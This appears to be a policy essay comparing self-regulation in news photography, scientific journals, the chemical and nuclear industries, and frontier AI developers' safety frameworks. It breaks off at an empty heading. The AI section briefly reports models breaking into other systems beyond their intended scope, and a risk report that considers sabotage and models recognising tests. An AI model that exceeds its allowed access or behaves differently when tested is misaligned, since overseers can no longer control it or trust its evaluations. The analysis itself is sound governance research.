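The system relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and has a public key that anyone can use to check that the private key made a signature. A certificate ties the public key to a named company. Under C2PA, a manufacturer can give each camera its own key and cancel a stolen one, which was hard with the earlier signing cameras.

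When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file. It writes a record containing the hash, the camera model, the time and, if the photographer wants, a name. It then signs the record and attaches it to the file.

When the photographer crops and lightens the picture in a program such as Photoshop, the program writes a new record. This record lists these kinds of edit and includes the camera's record and a new hash of the finished picture. The program signs it with the software maker's key. A news agency can add another record when it publishes the picture. Cropping therefore no longer makes the signature useless, as it did with the earlier cameras.

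A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks each signature, and looks up whether a recognised authority issued the certificates. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the last signature and identifies the company whose product signed it. The signer is usually the camera maker or software company rather than the photographer, so it did not witness the scene. Like the earlier codes, a valid record cannot rule out a staged scene or a photo of a screen, although Sony has added depth measurements to its system to detect flat subjects.

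A missing record proves nothing, because most cameras do not write one, many websites remove the data when they process an upload, and a screenshot does not copy it. A broken record shows that the file changed after the last signature, but the cause may be a cloned soldier or compression by a messaging app. The record can also list "retouching" without showing what the photographer retouched, so the editor still has to compare the published version with the original file.

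### Adoption, and the withdrawal of Nikon's certificates

Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Baker, in *World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI-generated imagery*, expected the practice to become common within a few years. Sony and Canon followed with professional models, at first mainly for news organisations. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach signed Content Credentials to every picture taken with their camera app, which brought the technology to far more people than professional cameras could.

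AP tested Sony's system in 2023, and AFP tried signed pictures during the 2024 American presidential election. OpenAI has attached provenance records to the images its generators make since early 2024, and TikTok and LinkedIn read these records to label some pictures. Anyone who wants to deceive can remove the record by taking a screenshot, so the labels mainly identify images from honest users.

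The best-known failure came from Nikon, which added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way round the system without stealing a signing key. The camera's multiple-exposure mode let a user lay a new frame over a raw file already on the memory card. Horshack used a file from a camera without Content Credentials, and the Z6III signed the result as if it had taken the whole picture.

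Nikon suspended the service and had to revoke all the certificates it had issued, because the fault was in the camera's software and any Z6III could have signed a false picture. Like Reuters' withdrawal of Hajj's whole archive, the revocation affected authentic pictures too.

### Prizes withdrawn in 2026

Contests that do not routinely collect original files have had to rely on the public to spot suspect entries. In April 2026 the lens maker Tokina withdrew a winning picture after Reddit users claimed that it was AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026). The picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools embed in an image's pixels. One Reddit user pointed out that the mark could also come from replacing the clouds, removing an object or enlarging the picture, and found a video by the photographer,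 Abu Elias, that seemed to show the same scene. The watermark shows that someone used an AI tool, but not how much of the picture the tool made. World Press Photo would have excluded the picture for any of the three edits, so its analysts would not have needed to work out how much of it was AI-generated.

The National Wildlife Federation disqualified the winner of its Garden for Wildlife contest, a picture of an owl under the northern lights, after an outcry on Instagram. PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026) reports that the federation and photographers disagreed about which rule the picture broke. In May the camera maker Hasselblad removed a photographer from the 70 finalists of its Masters competition after confirming a violation, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026).

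### The cilia video

The most closely documented case of the year was a scientific video. Nikon's microscope business runs an annual contest, Small World in Motion, for films made through a microscope. On 16 September 2026 it gave first prize to a film by Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The caption said the film showed cilia, the tiny hairs that clear the airways, beating abnormally in a child with a rare disease called primary ciliary dyskinesia. News outlets around the world shared it.

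Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed the disease for 20 years at the University of Leicester, was the first to say publicly that the video was fake. He told the BBC that he "knew immediately that the video was fabricated," according to bdnews24.com's *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026). Within two days, other specialists were asking what the video showed.

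Their reasons are in the *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* (2026), signed by Pleasantine Mill of the University of Edinburgh and other scientists, clinicians and patient representatives. Real airway cilia are 6 to 7 thousandths of a millimetre long, and the nucleus of the cell beneath them is 8 to 10. In the film, the cilia looked ten times longer than the apparent nuclei, so their proportions were off by a factor of more than ten. The cells were also the wrong shape, and the film had no scale bar until people complained. TechSpot reported that an associate professor at the University of Florida noticed structures that "pop in and out of existence". Ian Donovan, a doctoral student in Texas, said the source image appeared to carry an AI tool's watermark.

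Xu admitted using AI, but said he had used it only to make features in a reconstructed greyscale recording easier to see. He said it had not generated the cilia or their movement, and that he had followed the rules. Nikon at first agreed, calling the AI a tool for enhancing microscope data, "not for image generation from scratch" (Khedkar, 2026, *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*). It later changed the caption to describe the film as a rendition and reopened the case.

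Nikon's first answer left out most of the possible cases, because a picture can contain invented cells without being generated from scratch. The open letter proposed a better boundary, between "transforming what was recorded and generating what was not". That boundary permits false colour, which scientists use routinely. Xu had said that the regions beneath the cilia were "rendered", and the boundary would not permit them if the microscope did not record them.

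The greyscale recording would probably have settled the matter. Nikon's rules banned AI-generated videos and gave it the right to ask for the original. On 8 October, three weeks after the award, Pleasantine Mill was still asking Nikon to release the recording and collecting signatures for the letter (*Please sign and share*, 2026). The next day Nikon (2026) announced that the film had broken its rules on generative AI. It moved a Vietnamese entrant's film of a roundworm into first place and said it would revisit its rules and evaluation procedures. It said the decision did not judge Xu's reputation or intent.

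The judges, including experts in microscopy, had missed what a specialist in the disease saw at once. A forensic program might have detected the watermark, but Hirst relied on knowing how long cilia are. News photographs get this kind of scrutiny when they are seen by someone who was at the event or knows the street. Most contest entries and many news pictures have no such viewer. A less famous film might have kept its prize.

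Nikon refused to tell Khedkar what its checks involved and did not publish the recording with its decision. The specialists therefore learned that the film was ineligible, but not how much of it had been recorded through the microscope.

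## Which conditions made the rules work

### What counts as working

In the 1990s, the leading agencies and newspapers punished photographers for adding or removing content in news pictures. They still do in 2026, although the tools for altering pictures have become far cheaper and better. In that sense the rules worked, but photographers kept breaking them. World Press Photo excluded nine entries for alteration in 2024, ten years after it began requiring finalists' original files.

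The evidence is good on what the profession punished but poor on how many photographers complied, because nobody knows how many breaches went unnoticed. The small number of dismissals could mean that most photographers obeyed or that most editors never looked. Allan Detrich had been altering pictures for about five years when other newspapers' photographs of the same scene exposed him. World Press Photo's checks come closest to a systematic count. In the five contests with full figures, its analysts found alteration in 62 of 743 entries, or about one in twelve, though finalists are not typical of daily news pictures.

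### The cases side by side

The table rates the cases on reputational stakes, detectability and the concentration of gatekeepers. Official pictures have two rows because governments and royal households now publish some pictures through agencies and others on their own accounts.

| Case | Reputational stakes | Detectability | Concentration of gatekeepers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire agencies | High | Medium | High | Ban held; agencies dropped photographers and withdrew archives |
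| Newspapers | High | Medium | Low | Ban held; papers dismissed photographers |
| World Press Photo finalists since 2015 | Low | High | High | Ban held; 4 to 13 per cent of checked entries broke it |
| Magazine covers | Low | Medium | Low | Alteration continued, sometimes with a credit or label |
| Advertising | Low | Low | Low | Alteration normal; a few countries require labels |
| Official handouts sent through agencies | Medium | Low | High | Agencies withdrew the best-known picture after distributing it |
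| Official pictures posted directly online | Low | High | Low | Alteration exposed but unpunished |

These ratings are judgements made knowing how each case ended, which makes it tempting to rate a failed case low on everything. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of three conditions statistically. But some pairs of cases differ in only one or two ways, so they are worth comparing closely.

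The clearest comparison is between the news pages and the covers of the same magazines. Editors refused to alter a picture of a fire but willingly altered a cover, because readers had different beliefs about what they were looking at, and the magazine therefore had more to lose if they learned that a news picture was altered. Neither detectability nor gatekeepers can explain the difference, since the same company employed the editors, owned the machines and decided what to print in both cases.

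Detectability was clearly not enough by itself. Readers could compare the White House's altered arrest picture with the original almost at once, but the spokesman promised more like it. The "high" rating for detectability is also partly due to luck, since a genuine photograph of the scene existed in both known American cases.

Three agencies dominate their market while newspapers number in the thousands, yet both enforced the same ban, so market concentration was not necessary for controlling employees. A newspaper that dismissed a photographer relied on other newspapers to take the same view, and they mostly did. Concentration mattered much more for controlling outsiders. The Princess of Wales's household needed a handful of agencies to carry its picture and was publicly embarrassed when they refused, whereas the White House did not need the agencies. The comparison is imperfect because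 the stakes also differed. The household wanted to look respectable in the newspapers, while the White House seemed to enjoy the row.

Advertising lacked all three conditions, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Judging by the other cases, the stakes were the condition the rules needed most.

### When a breach pays

Economists often analyse rule-breaking with a simple test. A breach pays when the gain, G, exceeds the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the loss that follows detection, L:

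G > p × L

Suppose a tidier picture is worth $200 to a staff photographer, perhaps because it gets a more prominent place on the page, and dismissal would cost $200,000 in future earnings. Altering the picture then pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in a thousand. Newspapers and agencies mostly checked original files only after somebody complained, but the penalty was heavy enough that even patchy checking should have deterred anyone who weighed the risk.

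The same test explains why exposure achieved nothing against the White House. If the people responsible want attention and a controversy brings it, L is zero or negative, so raising p cannot make the breach unprofitable. For magazine covers, G was large because covers sell the issue, and L was small.

The contests are harder to explain. A finalist gains from an altered picture only by winning with it, and World Press Photo checks the file behind any picture that could win, so p is close to one for anyone who could gain. L includes the prize that an honest version might have won, and sometimes the photographer's other entries as well. On this test nobody should enter an altered picture, yet about one finalist in twelve did.

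Photographers entered altered pictures partly because altering a picture and choosing a file to enter were separate decisions, made at different times. Many had altered the picture months earlier, for a gallery or a client, when no contest analyst was going to look at it. When they later chose a file to enter, they could send the altered version or go back to the original and process it again, which takes time and requires remembering that something is missing from the altered version. World Press Photo does not name those it excludes, so a photographer whose altered file was rejected was no worse off than one who had not entered.

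Most entrants also had good reason to think nobody would check their files, since World Press Photo requests them for only a small share of entries. A photographer who thinks about the average entry will see a tiny chance of a check, even though a check is almost certain for every entry that gets far enough to matter.

Some photographers tidied a picture out of habit without calculating the risk, and no value of p or L affects a person who does not believe they have broken a rule.

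The contest's check was good at keeping altered pictures from winning but much less effective at stopping photographers from altering them. Exclusions for alteration rose in 2017 and 2018 despite the five-year ban for repeat offenders. A staff photographer risks dismissal with every picture filed, whereas a contest entrant risks being told privately, weeks later, that they have lost the chance at a prize few expected to win.

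### A clear rule, cheap compliance and an old norm

Several things besides stakes and detection made the ban on adding and removing content easier to keep, and the contests offer good evidence that one of them was the clarity of the rule. The same analysts check the same files for both alteration and toning, so the difference between the two lies mainly in the rule. Comparing the files shows whether a lamp post has been removed but not whether a shadow is too dark, which is why juries' decisions on toning varied so much. Campbell argued that forensic software would never show unequivocally that a picture is acceptable, because photographers use the same tools for legitimate and illegitimate changes. The ban avoids that difficulty because it concerns what is in the picture, not which tool the photographer used.

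The ban was also easy to obey. A photographer who left a stranger's legs in the frame had a slightly worse picture but less work to do. Rival photographers were under the same ban, so following it put nobody at much of a disadvantage. Because this was true almost everywhere in news, its importance is easy to overlook. Editors never adopted the ban where leaving a picture alone was expensive, as on a cover that had to sell the magazine.

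The profession had disapproved of faking news pictures long before it had computers. Campbell found that organisations commissioning photographers directly often relied on trust in the photographer's ethics, and sometimes discussed what was acceptable before the assignment. Such a conversation can be short only if both sides already agree on nearly everything. Norway's law on retouched advertisements had no such agreement behind it, and the authorities have punished nobody under it. But the norm against faking always came together with the reputational stakes, because both existed for the same reason: people took news pictures as records. The photographic cases therefore don't show whether an industry with equally high stakes but no inherited norm could have built one quickly.

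Finally, the penalty for a breach fell mainly on someone other than the employer. An agency that dropped a photographer within days lost one supplier and showed its clients that it was strict. This gave employers good reason to act fast and probably explains much of their severity. It also meant that the rules worked much better on the people who supplied pictures than on those who published them. A manager is known to have lost a job in only one of the five best-known cases, and publications were lenient about alterations made in their own offices.

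### Figures in scientific papers

Biomedical journals face a similar problem, because in many papers the images are the evidence. A Western blot, for example, is a laboratory image that shows proteins as dark bands, and a researcher can copy a band as easily as a photographer can copy a puff of smoke.

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, searched by eye for duplicated images in 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8 per cent. In 230 of these, the same image appeared twice under different descriptions, which could easily be an honest mistake. In 356, the copy was shifted, rotated or flipped, and in 196 there were signs of changes within the image itself, such as duplicated bands or groups of cells. They could not establish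 intent, but thought the last two groups were more likely to involve misconduct because the changes took conscious effort.

The rate was 12.4 per cent in the *International Journal of Oncology* and 4.3 per cent in *PLoS One*, which supplied the most papers. It was 0.3 per cent in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, whose editors inspect every manuscript for image manipulation before publication. Bik and colleagues took the low rate as a sign that the inspection worked.

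It probably did, but a comparison between journals is weak evidence of how much. Duplications were also rarer in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's papers, so some of the difference may come from who submits to which journal. More importantly, Bik and colleagues counted duplications in published papers. Editors who catch a doctored figure before publication lower that count even if researchers submit just as many. World Press Photo's checks likewise reduced manipulation among its prizewinners. Inspecting every file reduces the manipulation the public sees, but it may not change what people submit.

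Fewer than 2 per cent of papers from 1995 to 2002 had duplications, but the rate jumped to 3.6 per cent in 2003 and then stayed at around 4 per cent. Low resolution may have hidden some duplications in the older papers. Bik and colleagues suggested several reasons for the rise, including the spread of editing software and the decline of professional photographers, who had once helped authors prepare figures. Similarly, Detrich's alterations dated from the years when he processed his own pictures away from the newsroom.

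They also checked other papers by the first and last authors listed on 559 of the problem papers. For 39 per cent of the 559, they found at least one more paper with duplicated images. Of all the additional papers, 11.1 per cent had duplicated images, almost three times the rate in the original sample. This supports the newspapers' practice of reviewing a dismissed photographer's older work.

The weak point is the number of journals. Bik and colleagues warned that authors with something to hide could avoid the journals that screen, so all journals would need to act together. Later counts suggest that this has not happened. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) lists rates of 6.1 per cent in one journal, 16 per cent in another and more than 25 per cent in a third. It also reports problems in 40 per cent of its own sample, animal studies of a type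 of stroke, and low rates of correction by publishers. These figures show that finding a duplicated image does little good if the publisher has little to lose by leaving it alone. They do not show a rising trend, because each research team chose a different field or journal, and some may have chosen one they already suspected.

Automation may make screening cheap enough to become common. In *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, Bucci (2018) ran software on a random set of papers and on everything one journal had published, and concluded that the level of manipulation was alarming. In *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (2025), the American Society for Microbiology described how its journals had adopted a screening program. Part of its argument was that checking before publication saves money, because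 it takes much less staff time than corrections and retractions afterwards.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The best-studied case of self-regulation without penalties is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association started in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to run a programme for reducing pollution but set no target. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

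King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and industry branch, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

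The firms that joined were on average dirtier than comparable firms. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis more slowly. The slower improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this stricter test could detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left during the period. They said the data gave good reason to doubt that joining helped and weaker reason to claim that it did harm. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

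Their explanation was opportunism. A firm with a poor record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and carry on as before, as long as outsiders could not tell it apart from better members. Lenox later described the problem more generally in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). He pointed out that the harm from a failure often falls on the whole industry, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

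News photography mostly avoided this problem. According to polls that King and Lenox cite, people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish one company from the industry as a whole. But newspaper readers knew which paper had run Brian Walski's composite on its front page. The *Los Angeles Times* was trying to repair its own reputation, and it could act without persuading its competitors or waiting for a trade association. American competition law can also limit the penalties that a trade association imposes on its members, while an employer can dismiss an employee.

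King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and can see what its members do. Press photography had such outsiders without having to recruit them because its product is public, whereas a chemical plant's products don't show outsiders how the plant is run. A blogger could enlarge the smoke in a photo of Beirut, and a rival photographer could compare two pictures of the same baseball team.

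Later studies of Responsible Care disagree. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. This is a large effect, given that plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year.

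But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, also published in 2013, that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the benefit's size is very uncertain, though both estimates show one. The most likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an accident hurts the firm that has it, through lost production, damaged equipment and injured staff, so sharing good practice helps firms do what they already want to do. Cutting routine emissions mostly benefits other people and costs the firm money, and the programme seems not to have reduced them.

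The association responded to its critics by making independent third-party certification compulsory from 2005, which was close to what King and Lenox had recommended. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports a similar test on accidents at 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, again with no significant effect. A certifier only checks whether a plant meets the code, so if the code requires a pollution programme but no particular reduction, the certifier can approve a plant that pollutes as much as before.

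King has since drawn wider lessons from this and other programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* The conditions he lists are outside pressure, from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation; impartial checks on compliance; and a forum in which members can revise the rules. The results on certification suggest that impartial checks do little good without the other conditions. The press faced pressure from clients and readers, but it had hardly any routine checks except in the contests.

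### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The strongest case for industry self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) described the result as a surprising success. As the title suggests, the companies depended on one another, because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry.

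The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described how INPO's inspections worked around 2010. Every two years, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. About a third of the team worked at other companies' plants and joined only for that inspection. The team spent two weeks on site, plus further weeks on preparation and review, and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

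Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out their plants' grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the ratings and charged better-rated plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

INPO kept its grades secret from the public, as World Press Photo does with its exclusions, but it told the people whose opinion mattered to a chief executive. Competitors and the insurer knew the grades, and INPO notified the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, of serious problems at particular plants. World Press Photo tells neither a photographer's employer nor any other contest about an exclusion. A penalty can still be strong when the public doesn't learn the offender's name, so long as someone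 with power over the offender does.

Penalties in the nuclear industry also reached top executives, whereas managers usually kept their jobs when a newsroom dismissed a photographer. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to close, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

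Safety did improve after the accident. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991 and estimated the risk that each would end in an unplanned shutdown, which often puts heavy stress on the equipment. Compared with the years before the accident, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980 to 1985 and nearly 50 per cent lower in 1986 to 1991. Most of the improvement came at plants that had been among the worst, while plants with moderate or low risks mostly showed no significant change. Peer pressure should produce that pattern, because it falls hardest on the worst performers.

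Pressure from the regulator should produce the same result, and the figures cannot separate its effect from INPO's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission brought in its own plan after the accident, inspected plants more closely and forced several to stay shut for years. David and colleagues credited efforts led by the regulator. Every American company operating or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so members cannot be compared with non-members, as they could be in the chemical industry.

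People in the industry tend to play down the government's part. Claims Journal (2010) reported that INPO worked by involving chief executives and giving harsh but private reviews, not through federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. The comparison is useful because the same man ran both, but it does not show that the reviews would have had the same effect without a regulator. According to King and Lenox, Rees himself called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the regulator closed Peach Bottom.

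The oil spill commission also described two cases in which self-regulation failed without a credible threat of government intervention. In 2004 the American financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. Electricity companies wrote a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash after political opposition had blocked government rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

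News photography's rules lasted without a regulator. Clients and employers could do most of what a regulator would have done, because they could see the photos, refuse to buy them and end a photographer's career. Following the rules also cost almost nothing. Banks and power companies could save much more by breaking their rules, and their customers could not see the problems until it was too late.

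Even INPO's influence depends on companies needing it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups that have never built a reactor. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the regulator, said they were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not yet benefited from it. One company said it hoped to join within the year, and three others left the possibility open. Insurers may determine whether more companies join, because they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

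## Frontier AI developers' voluntary rules, 2023 to 2026

The nuclear industry set up INPO after a reactor partly melted down, and chemical companies started Responsible Care after Bhopal. Frontier AI developers began writing safety rules in 2023 without a comparable disaster behind them. Their rules mostly concern harms that might happen, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

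### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks. They would protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief could copy) and let outsiders report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated sound and pictures, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Nine more companies had signed by the following summer. There was no penalty for breaking the promises, and few were specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company had broken them.

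The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for sharing safety research and good practice. It is closer to a trade association than to INPO, because it does not send teams to inspect and grade its members.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards, and would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below its own limits. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Because the companies chose their own limits, a company with lax limits could easily keep its promise.

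At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team and then an independent outsider check that the monitoring works, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should also make sure their models do not break into other systems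 in unintended ways. Three signatories had recently admitted that their models had done this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding.

### Anthropic's framework, step by step

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The idea came partly from METR, a research group that tests AI models. One of the people who developed it with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a main goal was a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would have to hurry to build them.

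The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. Two cover models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, another covers models that could sabotage work where people rely on them heavily, and the fourth covers models that could automate research or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached the fourth threshold, so that threshold best shows how the framework operates.

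Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace or faster, if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

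Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough to meet the threshold, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

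No fixed test decides whether progress has doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance, but the company dropped that requirement in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. It now relies on written arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

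An argument can use evidence that nobody foresaw when writing a test, but the result depends on who weighs that evidence, as it did when contest juries judged toning. In one week of November 2026, informed people applied the definition differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The next day Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment, concluded in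 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the line.

On 9 November Anthropic published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged not to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

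The policy lists safeguards for this threshold in two columns, one of which covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, run ambitious security research projects, and examine its models for bad tendencies. It also planned to build an internal system that would find ways round its safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

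The other column sets out much stricter recommendations for the whole industry. A developer should be able to make a convincing case that nobody, including its own chief executive and spies backed by a leading state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this column on its own. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay development until it can make such a case. If it has strong evidence that all of its competitors are well protected, it promises to delay until it matches their safeguards. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. A company in a close race with less careful rivals, which is the most likely situation, can therefore cross the threshold and continue development.

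Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is good enough and whether the company goes ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version.

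### Looser promises

Newspapers and agencies usually tightened their rules after a breach, whereas AI developers have often loosened theirs, sometimes shortly before the old rule would have become burdensome to follow.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished one set of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to show the safety margin it had promised in one area. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably right. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. Most newspapers did not voluntarily disclose such small lapses, but most of Anthropic's would not have broken its new rules.

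In May 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next security level protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released its model Claude Opus 4 under that level. The company explained that the main danger at that stage was large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them, and that few employees could steal one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and be more open about its decisions. According to the new policy, the main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do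 safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI had added a similar exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company can relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and must announce the adjustment publicly.

Self-regulation is difficult in a competitive industry. Photojournalists hardly had this problem, because they gave up so little by obeying their ban on manipulation, whereas an AI developer that pauses may lose customers and its lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic's safety policy treats that same development as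 a reason for stronger protections.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the new risk reports and published goals but noted that both still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Both points are reasonable, though an abandoned promise leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

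Some later changes tightened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust demand an outside review of a risk report and gave it a veto over who carries out such reviews. In July it began requiring itself to disclose whenever it removes something from a public report. The July update also narrowed the research threshold by clarifying that AI could greatly speed up the work without crossing it if overall progress were merely steady. Four months later the company said it had crossed the threshold anyway. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed the July text as current.

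### Scores from outside

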